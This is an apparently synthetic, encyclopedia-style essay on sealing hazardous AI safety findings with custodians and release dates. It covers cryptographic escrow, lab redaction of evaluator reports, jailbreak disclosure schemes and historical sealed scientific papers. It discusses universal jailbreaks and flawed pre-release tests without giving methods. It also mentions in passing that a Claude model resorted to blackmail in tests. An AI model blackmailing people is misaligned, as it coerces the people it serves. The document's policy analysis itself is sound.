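# Escrowed and time-locked disclosure of safety research

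## What is escrowed, time-locked disclosure?

Escrowed, time-locked disclosure delays the release of research findings that seem too hazardous or sensitive to publish now but ought to become public later. Researchers seal their paper, data or code in a package and give the package, or the key that opens it, to a third party, who opens it on an agreed date or after an agreed event. The word "escrow" comes from commerce, where a neutral party holds money or documents until buyer and seller have met their terms. In AI safety research, the sealed material might be an account of how a safeguard fails, or test results that a company would rather not discuss yet.

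The case for such an arrangement is that a laboratory can always publish a finding later but cannot take it back after publishing it. Ovadya and Whittlestone (2019), in *Reducing Malicious Use of Synthetic Media Research*, call this the "access ratchet": once a technology has become easy to get and use, that change is generally irreversible. But withholding a finding also has a downside. As *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020) points out, the same publication can help both people who want to misuse a technology and people who want to stop them, and defenders cannot act on a finding they never see. A researcher who seals a finding for later release hopes to delay publication and guarantee that the delay ends.

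### Information hazards

In *Information Hazards* (2011), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined an information hazard as a risk that arises from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. By this definition, anyone who withholds a finding as an information hazard is also asserting that the finding is true, and outsiders can do little to check that while it remains sealed.

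Bostrom describes several kinds of hazard. A data hazard comes from specific information, such as a weapon blueprint. An idea hazard comes from a general idea whose details a capable developer can work out alone. Sometimes just learning that something is possible leads people to replicate it. An attention hazard arises when someone points to a dangerous possibility that is already in the open literature. Ovadya and Whittlestone add the product hazard, which is software that a person with almost no skill can use to do harm. AI researchers also use the term more broadly. In its internal secrecy policy, the AI company Conjecture gives as an example any information that would hasten artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people at most tasks.

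Sealing a file protects data and software well enough. Ideas are harder to protect, because a careless announcement can reveal the idea even while the file stays sealed. Bostrom also warned that clumsy attempts to suppress an idea often backfire, because an adversary who notices may infer that the idea is valuable and work harder on it.

### The parts

The *depositor* is the researcher or organisation that hands over the finding, and the *deposit* is the sealed package. The *custodian* is the third party that keeps the deposit, its key, or both. Some depositors will prefer to divide control among several *trustees*, each of whom holds one share of the key or one vote on release.

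The *release condition* is the date or event on which the custodian is to open the deposit. An event may never happen, so a careful agreement adds a *backstop date*, after which the deposit opens regardless. The last part is the *public notice*, a published statement that the deposit exists, which also explains why the depositor sealed it and when someone will review it. The notice lets outsiders know to complain if the deposit stays shut. If there were no custodian, the public would have only the depositor's promise to open it.

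### Keys and fingerprints

A deposit is usually a computer file, which the depositor seals by encrypting it. Encryption uses a key to turn readable data, the plaintext, into unreadable ciphertext, and decryption turns it back. *Guideline for Using Crypto Standards in the Fed. Gov't*, from the US standards agency NIST, defines a key as what allows a person who knows it, but not a person without it, to reverse the operation. The method of encryption can be public because the secrecy depends on the key, a string of digits short enough to print on a sheet of paper. This makes custody much easier, since the custodian can copy a large encrypted file to many places for safekeeping and only the short key needs guarding.

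The simplest encryption systems use one secret key to both lock and unlock a file. Public-key systems use two keys, a public one that the owner shares with everyone and a private one that the owner keeps secret. Anyone can lock a file with the public key, but only the private key opens it, and nobody can feasibly compute the private key from the public one. A custodian that posts its public key on a website can therefore receive sealed files from depositors it has never met. The owner can also sign a document with the private key, and anyone with the public key can check who signed it and that nobody has altered it since.

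A hash function, unlike encryption, needs no key. It turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length, which NIST's glossary entry *Cryptographic hash function* likens to a fingerprint of the file. Nobody can feasibly work backwards from a fingerprint to a file that produces it, or find two different files with the same fingerprint. Changing even a comma in the document changes the fingerprint. Encryption lets a keyholder recover the document later, whereas a hash only lets someone who obtains the document confirm that it is the one the depositor fingerprinted. A fingerprint published for that purpose is a *hash commitment*.

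### One finding, from sealing to release

Suppose several AI companies run the same test on their models before release, and a small research group discovers that the test can pass a model that should fail. The group's write-up explains how to get the false pass, and the companies need time to replace the test.

1. The group decides what is hazardous and what is not, and privately warns the companies that use the test. A deposit does not replace this warning.
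2. The group assembles the paper, the code, the raw results and instructions for running everything. It computes a hash of the whole package and then encrypts the package.
3. A university library agrees to act as custodian and takes the encrypted file. The group splits the key into five shares, so that any three rebuild it and fewer reveal nothing, gives one to each of five trustees, and destroys its own copy of the key. The release condition is that every company has replaced the test. The backstop date is eighteen months away.
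4. On the same day the group publishes its notice. It contains the hash, the names of the library and the trustees, the release condition, the backstop date and the date of the first review. The group describes the subject only as "the reliability of a pre-release test" and does not name the test.
5. After six months the trustees review the deposit. They ask how many companies have switched, and whether there has been any *rediscovery*, that is, whether others have found the same flaw independently. If another group has already published it, continued secrecy protects very little.
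6. In the fourteenth month the last company switches. Three trustees combine their shares, and the library decrypts and publishes the package. Readers compute the hash for themselves and compare it with the one in the notice.

The wider research community can find out whether the group was right only at this point. The finding may be wrong even if every step went perfectly, because nobody in the first five steps had to test it.

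The third step matters most because, had the group kept the only key, the release would have depended on its goodwill, record-keeping and continued existence. *Sealed predictions a solution*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, describes a similar problem in building a small web app for sealed claims. It explains that leaving the private key with the user makes the eventual decryption very hard to organise. The app's makers therefore let their server see each claim before encrypting it, which makes release easier but requires users to trust whoever runs the server.

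### How a deposit differs from its neighbours

Under permanent secrecy, a finding stays closed until someone acts to open it. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) cites two American examples: the Atomic Energy Act, which classifies information on nuclear weapon design from the start, and the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, which lets the government forbid publication of patent applications that bear on national security. A deposit with a backstop date instead opens by default on that date if nobody acts.

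An ordinary press embargo also ends on a set date, but it lasts only days or weeks, and the journalists bound by it already have the text. Redaction removes passages from a published document with no promise to release them later. Controlled access lets approved readers in immediately but sets no date for anyone else. A depositor can combine redaction or controlled access with a deposit, for example by publishing a redacted version now and sealing the full one.

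Of the practices related to a deposit, staged release of an AI model is the easiest to confuse with it. The best-known case is GPT-2, a text-generating model from OpenAI. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes how OpenAI released the smallest of four versions, with 124 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), in February 2019. Versions with 355 million and 774 million parameters followed in May and August, and the full version, with 1.5 billion, came out in November. Between releases, OpenAI looked for misuse and studied the risks with outside partners. But it had described the model publicly from the start, and Solaiman and colleagues conceded that motivated people could replicate the results whether or not OpenAI released the remaining versions. Students at two universities did replicate the model.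 OpenAI was delaying access to a model that others largely knew how to build, whereas a depositor withholds the method itself.

Companies still ration models in this way. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), about 50 organisations received early access to its model Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 to search their own software for flaws, and in June the company extended the programme to roughly 150 more. Anthropic explained in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) that it wanted to give defenders time before similar models became generally available. Leaks can cut such periods short. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) records that the weights of the image generator Stable Diffusion, the numbers needed to run it, leaked 12 days after its makers first offered hosted access. A deposit can also leak through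 anyone who has read the plaintext or can assemble enough of the key.

### Where the vocabulary comes from

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) suggested that researchers in areas of special concern might assess the risks of a result before deciding how openly to publish it. The argument over GPT-2 a year later tended to focus only on whether OpenAI should publish. Ovadya and Whittlestone thought this framing polarised people, and they divided the decision into content (what to release), timing (when) and distribution (to whom).

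Their list of timings supplied the words that a deposit agreement needs. Besides immediate release, it has four entries:

- *Timed release* happens on a date fixed in advance, which leaves an interval for others to prepare defences.
- *Periodic evaluation* means that someone reassesses the risk at intervals, for instance every two months.
- *Evented release* waits for an outside event, such as another group replicating or publicising the same technology.
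- *Staged release* puts out successively more powerful systems, on a schedule or in response to events.

Each has a weakness when used alone. A fixed date may arrive before any defence exists, a reviewer can keep renewing a restriction indefinitely, and an event may never happen. The invented research group therefore combined all three. Ovadya and Whittlestone were writing about synthetic media, such as faked video and cloned voices, and they listed options without arguing for any of them.

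The code of practice proposed in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) is the nearest thing to a deposit in the current literature on research norms. It includes a four-level "disclosure ladder" meant to let researchers show their evidence without handing over dangerous capabilities.

| Level | What researchers release |
|---|---|
| L0, public | Code, data where the law allows, the evaluation pipeline, overall results and a summary of known uncertainties |
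| L1, public with redactions | Public material without the prompts, model weights or attack details that would add to capabilities, plus a logged reason |
| L2, controlled access | Sensitive material, to vetted outsiders who try to replicate or break the result |
| L3, delayed release | The existence of the restriction and the reason for it now; the material itself once risks have fallen or mitigations exist |

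Navaie describes L3 as "time-locked release". Its first part amounts to a public notice and is a good template. For any restriction, a review committee signs a public log entry that lists the level applied, the categories of material withheld, the date for re-evaluation and the members who signed. The release terms are looser than the label suggests. Release depends on a judgement that risks have fallen, and on the re-evaluation date the committee only considers wider release. Critics may contest a restriction that runs past that date, but the definition of L3 includes neither an outside custodian nor a backstop date, so a laboratory could comply in full while keeping the only copy in its own building. The code is also untested, and Navaie calls for trials before institutions adopt it widely.

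### Four jobs

People deposit safety research for at least four reasons: to delay a hazard, to establish who made a finding first, to let outsiders check a claim, and to prevent later suppression. These purposes require different mechanisms.

Researchers can delay disclosure simply by keeping their work private. *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research* (Whittlestone and Ovadya, 2019) describes a disagreement over how much delay helps. Sceptics expect another group to develop and release the same thing anyway, while supporters answer that even a short delay helps if defenders use the time. A deposit adds a way to end the delay, which requires encryption and a person or mechanism that will release the key at the right moment. In *time-lock encryption*, for example, a network of servers publishes the key at a chosen time.

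Priority, the credit for having found something first, requires much less. *Is there a convenient way to make sealed predictions*, a question on LessWrong, notes that many people claim to have ideas about building advanced AI that they consider too hazardous to publish, and asks for a way to register such ideas sealed and collect the credit later. The simplest answer in the replies was to post a hash. A hash commitment with a *trusted timestamp*, outside evidence that the hash existed by a certain time, establishes priority without a custodian. Anthropic already keeps a public ledger of hash commitments for software vulnerabilities that its models have found, and reveals the details later. But a hash doesn't oblige anyone to publish, so an author whose idea turns out badly can simply never mention it again.

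The main weakness of sealed disclosure is that it makes claims hard to check. Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026) argue in *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* that developers routinely withhold the material needed to evaluate claims that a model is safe, so the most consequential claims are often the least reproducible. A deposit does nothing about this until it opens, and its fingerprint doesn't show whether the result is true. For the claim to be checked sooner, the depositor must give vetted readers access, as at Navaie's level L2. For some narrow statements about data, a *zero-knowledge proof* may work instead, since it shows that the statement is true without revealing anything else.

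Suppression is a different kind of threat because it may come from the depositor. A company may want to bury a sealed result that has become embarrassing, or new owners may want it deleted. Whittlestone and Ovadya wanted institutions strong enough that laboratories could not cite misuse "as an excuse for simply keeping research advances to themselves". To prevent suppression, the key must be out of the depositor's control, and copies of the file must be kept where the depositor cannot delete them, for example in a *dark archive*, a preservation archive that stays closed until a defined trigger event.

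Two purposes of escrow, limiting hazards and preventing suppression, conflict. A depositor worried mainly about the hazard will want the power to postpone disclosure if the danger turns out worse than expected, while a depositor or employee worried mainly about suppression will want nobody to have that power.

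## Which AI safety findings are held back today, and what would a deposit add?

Outsiders cannot count the safety findings that AI companies have not published. The evidence comes from evaluators who have worked inside the companies, contract wording, and employees who talk to reporters, usually anonymously and often after leaving. It shows that companies withhold material relevant to risk, but it is too limited to show how much.

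### What outsiders know

The best-documented case is from autumn 2026, when METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic could redact any non-public information from the published assessment, and METR could tell readers about any redactions and whether its findings depended on the missing material. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Its stated aim was to remove confidential information that could accelerate other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and list the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers can see roughly what is missing, but they have to take much of the reasoning on trust.

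Such evidence can matter a great deal. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) appeared the same day, after Anthropic had shown METR a private version of the risk report. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but thought they had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

Redaction is not always heavy. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in an earlier pilot, and METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) states that the redactions hid nothing important to its conclusions, except where the text notes otherwise.

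The terms of outside evaluation are still in dispute. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reported, citing two unnamed people, that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside evaluators publish. A month earlier, Anthropic's chief executive had said that evaluators should publish key findings "without editorial control". Another person told Reuters that what a company regards as crucial intellectual property can overlap with the evidence needed to judge a model's risk. *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) includes on-the-record replies from both companies. Anthropic said that evaluators it has worked with before decide what to publish, but that it reviews and signs off reports from new firms. OpenAI said that it removes secret details but does not seek to approve whole reports, and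 that it lets evaluators say when the cuts are large.

The evidence is weaker for research that companies do themselves. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, had made it harder to publish research. The newspaper's sources were seven current and former DeepMind scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). Investing.com's *Google’s DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025) says the new rules included a six-month embargo on certain papers and a requirement for several approvals. Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* says researchers also described the company holding back work that showed its own models performing worse and work on weaknesses in OpenAI's models. All three articles retell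 one newspaper report, so they count as one piece of evidence, and much of it concerns AI research in general.

More recent complaints are about what employees may say. In November, *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (Wilkins, 2026) reported that DeepMind staff in London object to contract terms that they say silence them on the risks of AI. Google says it does not apply the restriction on criticism to former employees and has already changed the contracts of new hires, according to *Google DeepMind* (Radar Digital, 2026). The researchers want the old contracts changed too.

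The fullest account of OpenAI holding back findings concerns its economic research. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light* summarises a WIRED report that the company had become "more guarded" about negative findings, such as data on jobs that AI might replace, and that at least two employees had left over it. Some of WIRED's sources were anonymous, but Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, spoke under his own name. When he left in 2024, he said it had become hard to publish on all the topics important to him, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research*. Fortune (2024) reported that the chief executive, Sam Altman, had earlier rebuked a board member for co-writing a safety paper that implicitly criticised the company. In October 2026, three safety researchers whom OpenAI had dismissed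 warned that their dismissals could deter colleagues from raising concerns or working with outside experts, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Fires Three AI Safety Researchers* (2026). The three are parties to a dispute, and their warning about future silence doesn't show that anyone has withheld a finding.

Other insiders describe milder restrictions. A former OpenAI policy researcher said that publishing required a growing number of steps, and that it was particularly difficult to publish a problem without a solution. But a former member of OpenAI's technical staff recalled that its main alignment team could mostly publish what it liked, and researchers at Anthropic have said they are largely free to publish if they think the write-up is worth the effort. These remarks are second-hand and come from unnamed people, but they suggest that much of the work goes unpublished simply because writing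 up a small result takes weeks that a researcher could spend on the next one. Companies also publish results that make them look bad. Anthropic, for example, drew hostile headlines when it reported that its model Claude had resorted to blackmail in tests.

Sandhaus and colleagues concluded in 2025 that driverless-car companies often keep crash data to themselves partly because they see safety knowledge as a competitive edge. AI companies may have the same motive wherever safety helps to sell a product. The comparison is loose, because car buyers already care about crashes and regulators can keep a driverless car off the road until its maker has shown that it is safe. The worst risks from AI, by contrast, fall on everyone, so a customer has little reason to pay extra for a vendor that reduces them slightly.

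### Why companies withhold, and whether a deposit would help

Preventing misuse is the most defensible reason for holding back a finding. The usual example is a universal jailbreak, a technique for getting round a model's safeguards that works across many kinds of harmful request. Publishing one before the developer has fixed it would help people misuse the model. But companies often demand silence for much longer than a fix takes. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, quote the terms of two bug bounties, programmes that pay outsiders for reporting flaws. For jailbreaks related to weapons of mass destruction, Anthropic forbids participants to disclose even resolved flaws without its express consent, and OpenAI puts "all prompts, completions, findings, and communications" under a non-disclosure agreement. Both writers have spent years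 breaking model safeguards and want these rules changed, but the quoted terms are better evidence than an anonymous complaint.

A deposit would help here by ending the silence either when every affected developer has fixed the flaw or on the backstop date. Long holds would probably achieve little anyway, because others are likely to rediscover the flaw. Research by one of the two found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two out of four leading models by combining simple public techniques. But some material does not become safer with time. If a test of dangerous capabilities contains information that would help someone build a weapon, no software update makes that information harmless, and a backstop date would still release it. That information should be kept under lasting controlled access, or the depositor should remove it and seal only the rest.

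A timed deposit is better suited to findings withheld for commercial advantage, because an advantage in AI fades quickly. Anthropic could have sealed the evidence it redacted from METR's assessment and agreed to open it after a year or two, when rivals would have less to learn from it. Readers could then eventually have checked METR's conclusions. Anthropic might object that information that speeds up rivals is also dangerous, and Conjecture's secrecy policy would class some of it as an information hazard. That objection could justify a longer delay, but it doesn't justify leaving out a release date.

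Findings withheld because they are embarrassing are the hardest case, since a company that wants to hide a result has no reason to deposit it and may have a legal reason not to. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite legal scholars who warned in 2024 that developers might avoid documenting risks because the record could later help plaintiffs prove negligence, and a deposit is such a record. A deposit helps only if the company commits to it before knowing the result, for instance by agreeing with an outside evaluator that the full findings of a planned test will go to a custodian whatever they are. Otherwise somebody else has to make the deposit, and an employee who did so might break a contract.

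Researchers also withhold test material to keep it out of training data. Developers train models on text from the web, so if a test's questions and answers appear there, a model may recall answers it was supposed to work out. Vishwarupe and colleagues call this contamination widespread. With a deposit, researchers would first publish a hash of the questions, then use the test in private and open the deposit when they retire it. Outsiders could then use the hash to confirm that the questions hadn't changed, and judge whether they were any good. The deposit would still need a backstop date, because a laboratory could otherwise keep it closed indefinitely by claiming that the test was still in use.

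### A clearinghouse for jailbreak reports

The proposal closest to a deposit comes from Barton-Cooper and Gleave, who start from how badly reporting works now. They say only OpenAI and Anthropic offer a concrete route for reporting jailbreaks, while Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) exclude jailbreaks from their disclosure programmes. Barton-Cooper emailed a universal jailbreak to SpaceXAI's safety address in October 2025 and received only an automated response. Google directs people to in-product feedback buttons, which have no place to describe the method. Companies that do accept reports grade the severity themselves, often by unpublished rules, and have an interest in grading it low.

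The two want an independent organisation to take over this work. It would accept reports year-round from researchers whose identity it had checked and grade them by a public standard, and outside specialists would confirm the serious ones. It would then notify every affected company and the relevant government bodies at once, under an embargo long enough to allow a fix. When the embargo ended, it would help the researcher publish with credit, pay a bounty from a fund the companies supply, and release statistics on how often each model fails and how long repairs take.

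Software security already has such a body in the CERT Coordination Center, at the Software Engineering Institute in the United States. Since 1988 it has received reports of software flaws, coordinated repairs among vendors and then helped publish the details, so no single vendor can suppress a finding indefinitely. In July 2026 researchers from MIT, Stanford and four other universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports of AI flaws into the same process. The tool is at an early stage and relies on AI companies choosing to take part.

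The clearinghouse would be a form of escrow, with an outside custodian and an embargo that ends. Its staff would also read each report and check whether the jailbreak works, which a sealed deposit does not allow. But Barton-Cooper and Gleave do not say how long an embargo may last, and "reasonable time to fix" leaves room for a slow company to ask for more. Under their proposal, researchers could describe their work at a high level after the embargo, but non-disclosure agreements would still cover the full prompts and the harmful outputs. That may well be wise, but the public would get a summary instead of the finding itself. The scheme also covers only flaws that an outsider can find by using a model, which leaves out most of what a company learns from its own research.

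### Confidential review at NeurIPS

In May 2026, Vishwarupe and colleagues proposed that NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, set rules for any paper claiming that a highly capable model is safe enough, falls below a danger threshold or is adequately protected. Authors would list each such claim, state which version of the model they tested and under what conditions, and choose one of three tiers for the evidence.

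| Tier | When it applies | What the authors provide | What the claim can support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | Release adds no material risk | Prompts, code, scoring rules and version details, enough for others to rerun the test | An ordinary scientific conclusion |
| Controlled | Release would be risky but confidential review is feasible | The evidence to a private panel or approved auditors; a summary and reasons for redaction to everyone else | A strong but qualified conclusion |
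| Restricted | Even confidential review is not feasible | The claim and the reasons for secrecy | Context only, never a case for releasing a model |

The controlled tier would begin in the second year as a pilot of at most five papers per conference cycle. The panel would have five to seven members serving three-year terms. They would be academics without recent funding from a leading AI laboratory, staff of government AI safety institutes, and staff of evaluators that do not get most of their money from one developer. Members would not review papers by anyone they had written with in the past five years. The conference would choose a host with the right expertise, such as a government institute, to receive the authors' evidence. The host would remove the authors' names and let the panel examine the material in a secure environment, with logged access and no local copies. The panel would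 then publish a statement of 200 to 500 words on how well the evidence supports the claim. Vishwarupe and colleagues estimate that five papers would take 200 to 300 hours of panel time.

Their invented example illustrates what such a review could catch. In it, a paper reports that a model stayed below a danger threshold on 2,400 secret prompts. The panel accepts the claim within its stated scope, but adds that the automated judge disagreed with most human graders on about 8% of a sample, and that the paper's calculation did not allow for this.

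The scheme's confidentiality agreements end when the conference publishes or rejects the paper, but no date or event obliges anyone to make the hidden evidence public, and the host has no duty to preserve it for later readers. The rules would also apply only when authors submit a paper, usually because they want credit for a reassuring result. A company with a worrying result could choose not to submit. Vishwarupe and colleagues address a related worry, that strict rules would drive companies away, by arguing that failure to meet even the controlled tier is informative. That argument works for a claim that a company has made publicly, but not for a finding that outsiders have never heard of.

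### The Frontier Model Forum agreement

Only one of the three arrangements is already in operation, and it is run by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. In March 2025, all its member firms signed an agreement to share information about flaws in models, threats such as attempts to break into them, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. The forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* describes the sharing as voluntary and open only to members.

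Members have used the channel to exchange collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols, among other things, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* from February 2026. The update also announces a plan to try sharing with AI companies outside the forum. It is the forum's own account and gives no figures. Barton-Cooper and Gleave have asked for public information on how much the companies use the channel.

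The agreement can get a warning to other developers quickly, but it changes little for everyone else. The forum's announcements don't mention a date when shared material becomes public or any notice that a particular finding exists, and the forum considers some of the resources it plans to build "too sensitive to release publicly". Exchanges with governments are looser still. The Frontier Model Forum (2026) describes them as voluntary and possibly informal, shaped by what both sides find useful to share.

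None of these proposals or reports describes a working escrow for AI safety research. Anthropic's ledger of hashes and Navaie's disclosure ladder each provide part of one, but neither has an outside custodian.

### Would escrow make withholding respectable?

Critics can argue that deposits would give companies a respectable way not to publish. A laboratory that withholds a finding today has to defend its silence, but after making a deposit it could point to a custodian, a date and a responsible-sounding notice. Researchers who would have published at once might come to treat sealing as the cautious default.

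The history of bug bounties gives this worry some support. Under the older norm in software security, a researcher kept quiet for a few months while the vendor repaired the flaw, and then published. Bounties were meant to encourage disclosure by offering payment and an official channel, but many came with non-disclosure agreements that had no end date, and in places these prevented disclosure. Barton-Cooper and Gleave recount how legal scholars have documented the resulting erosion of the older norm.

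But without a deposit, the research would often not be published at all. The evidence that Anthropic redacted from METR's assessment has no announced release date, and a jailbreak submitted under the bounty terms can stay secret long after the fix. In both cases, a deposit with a backstop date would put more on the public record than the present arrangement does. The same deposit would only delay a paper that was about to be posted next week, and a two-year deposit would be worse than a six-month embargo that reliably ended in publication. The strength of the objection therefore depends on what depositors would otherwise have done, which nobody has measured.

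The rules for deposits can make sealing less attractive to those who could publish. Vishwarupe and colleagues would not let evidence that nobody may examine support a claim that a model is safe to release. Under that rule, a company would get no credit for a sealed result until a qualified outsider had checked it or the deposit had opened. Sealing would then lend much less of the respectability that critics fear, and people with hazardous findings could still use a deposit.

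Companies may still need outside pressure to disclose their findings. Anthropic accepts reports of cyber jailbreaks in its model Fable 5 without a non-disclosure agreement and lets researchers publish once they have coordinated the timing, but it keeps its programme for weapons-related jailbreaks closed. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference more to outside pressure than to the severity of the risk, since the open programme followed a US government intervention that cut off access to the model within days of its launch. Evaluators also have some leverage while they negotiate publication rights, and they could ask companies to deposit whatever they redact with a custodian, with a set release date.

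## What happened when scientists sealed or withheld hazardous results before?

Learned societies have kept sealed papers for scientists since at least 1697. Most depositors wanted credit or safekeeping, but in a few later cases someone thought the contents too dangerous to print. Six cases are well enough documented to compare. One of them, Wolfgang Doeblin's mathematics, shows what can happen to a deposit left in an archive for sixty years, though it was never hazardous.

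| Material | Held by | Release condition | Opened or published |
|---|---|---|---|
| French paper on nuclear chain reactions, 1939 | French Academy of Sciences | The authors' request | August 1948 |
| Doeblin's mathematics, 1940 | French Academy of Sciences | Request by the author or an heir | 2000 |
| Papers by Halban and Kowarski, 1940–41 | Royal Society, London | "Until conditions allow" | May 2007 |
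| American papers on fission, 1940–41 | The journal *Physical Review* | No fixed date; in practice, the end of the war | 1946 |
| Methods in two bird flu papers, 2011 | The authors and two journals | None agreed | May and June 2012 |
| Genetic sequence of a botulinum toxin, 2013 | The authors | A treatment that works | Late 2014 |

### Sealed envelopes in Paris

The oldest scheme is the *pli cacheté*, or sealed envelope, of the French Academy of Sciences, which grew out of rivalry between mathematicians. In March 1697 the marquis de l'Hospital left the Academy's secretary his answer to a problem set by Johann Bernoulli, and opened the packet himself four weeks later. In 1701 Bernoulli sent in some solutions to stay sealed until his brother Jakob had published his, an early example of a release condition. The first deposit under a regular procedure was in 1735, and there had been more than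 18,000 by 2012, according to a history in Pour la Science (2013) by members of the commission that now opens the envelopes. The Academy still handles about 50 a year, according to The Connexion's *France's sealed scientific secrets are unlocked 100 years after submission*.

Under the Académie des sciences' *Règlement des plis cachetés* (2004), researchers can deposit sealed envelopes to establish the date of a discovery without publishing it. The Academy records the date and a serial number on the envelope, in a register and on the depositor's receipt, which serves the same purpose as a trusted timestamp on a file. After two years the author can ask the Academy to open the envelope. A commission then reads the contents and decides what to do with them, so opening does not guarantee publication. The author can also take the envelope back unopened. Heirs can have it opened but cannot withdraw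 it. After a hundred years the Academy may open it without asking anyone, and may destroy whatever it sees fit.

These rules suit a scientist who wants credit, but they offer little protection against suppression, because an author can take the envelope back if he or his employer decides against disclosure. The hundred-year limit is also fairly new in practice, since unopened envelopes piled up until 1976, when the Academy created the commission to go through them.

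Few depositors asked for their envelopes to be opened. Lavoisier, Pasteur and Poincaré all left envelopes that stayed shut, perhaps because no rival disputed their priority. The commission has found little of value in most of the century-old envelopes it opens. Many of the chemical recipes from the late nineteenth century contained a basic error, and others described methods that chemists had since improved on or had discovered independently soon after the deposit.

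The physicist René Blondlot deposited at least four envelopes about "N-rays", a new kind of radiation that he believed he had discovered in 1903. The rays did not exist. Blondlot's assistant still reported seeing them after an American visitor, Robert Wood, secretly removed an essential part of the apparatus. The envelopes were good evidence of when Blondlot made his claim, but not of whether it was true.

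### The chain-reaction deposit of 1939

In 1939 physicists were trying to find out whether splitting uranium atoms could start a chain reaction, in which each split releases neutrons that split more atoms. Frédéric Joliot's group in Paris was one of the leading teams. When France went to war in September, the group stopped publishing, but Joliot, Hans von Halban and Lew Kowarski still wrote up their latest results and, on 30 October, deposited them with the Academy as envelope number 11,620. According to Delime (2022), a thesis that follows the group through the war, the envelope was opened on 10 August 1948 at Kowarski's insistence.

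There is no sign that the contents leaked, although the envelope presumably stayed in Paris through four years of German occupation, protected only by a seal. The deposit did less to secure credit for the French group. In September 1939 Kowarski had worked out a formula for predicting whether an arrangement of materials would sustain a chain reaction, and the group's next experiment agreed with it. The literature generally credits that formula to the physicist Enrico Fermi, which Delime attributes to the French silence during the war. British and American physicists, some of whom Kowarski soon worked alongside, did not know how much he had contributed. The envelope could prove what the French had known in 1939, but nobody opened it until others had already received the credit.

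### Doeblin's notebook

Some scientists used the envelopes to get round censorship. *On the Exchanges Between W. Doeblin and B. Hostinský* notes that during the occupation, researchers whom the authorities had silenced for racial or political reasons left their work with the Academy. There cannot have been many of them, since Pour la Science says the Academy took in few envelopes during the war.

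Wolfgang Doeblin, a German-born mathematician serving in the French army, made his deposit just before the occupation. He spent the winter of 1939–40 filling a school exercise book with work on an equation for where a diffusing particle is likely to be. According to Roelly, he told his mentor, Maurice Fréchet, that he was sending the manuscript to the Academy to keep it safe. The Academy registered it in February 1940, a few months before Doeblin died.

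For half a century, hardly anyone knew the envelope existed. The historian Bernard Bru learned of it while preparing a 1991 conference, when he found Doeblin's letter among Fréchet's papers. Opening it early required the consent of Doeblin's brother. A colleague of Bru's tried for years to get that consent without success, and the head of the Academy's commission obtained it in 2000. In *L'affaire Doeblin*, the mathematician Kahane (2006) remembers the shock of seeing a plain exercise book full of crossings-out. The notebook anticipated results that Kiyosi Itô and Joseph Doob reached independently in the following years, and Bru and Yor later explained the notebook's importance to an English-speaking audience.

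The deposit kept the notebook safe, but mathematicians got no use from it for sixty years, and by then others had rebuilt the theory without it. A public notice in 1940, or even a list of the envelopes whose authors had died, might have saved much of that time.

### The Royal Society's forgotten papers

Halban and Kowarski escaped to England in 1940 and continued their research at Cambridge. Their British colleagues thought the resulting papers too sensitive to publish and sent them to the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of science, for safekeeping. The physicists James Chadwick and Patrick Blackett and the engineer David Pye deposited them, according to the Royal Society's *Papers concerning nuclear fission by Hans von Halban and Lew Kowarski*. The papers were meant to be published eventually in the Society's *Proceedings*, according to its catalogue.

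The arrangement was casual from the start. Blackett sent four short papers with a covering letter in November 1940, in which he admitted, "I fear I forgot about them for some months", according to The Register's *Royal Society unearths top secret nuclear research* (2007). The Royal Society's *Letter and memorandum from J D Griffith Davies*, a reply dated 5 December, confirms that the Society had put a paper in its safe. Chadwick sent another paper in December 1941, sealed with wax that he had stamped with his thumb.

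The Society agreed to keep the papers sealed "until conditions allow" publication, a phrase that set no date and did not specify who would judge the conditions. The war ended in 1945, but the envelopes stayed shut until 31 May 2007, when the physicist Brian Cox broke the seals for the 75th anniversary of Chadwick's discovery of the neutron. In *Nuclear secrets*, Mills (2018), an archivist at the Society, counts twelve papers. The Society's librarian, Keith Moore, said that staff had found them only recently while cataloguing the archive, according to Enerzine.

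Moore offered two explanations for the long delay: research had moved so fast that the papers were soon out of date, and Cold War tension may have discouraged anyone from releasing them. Either could have justified waiting, but there is no record that anyone decided to wait. The same two physicists also had work under seal in Paris, where the Academy opened its envelope after nine years because one of the authors kept asking. In London, the people who had handed over the papers were not the authors and had less to gain from publication.

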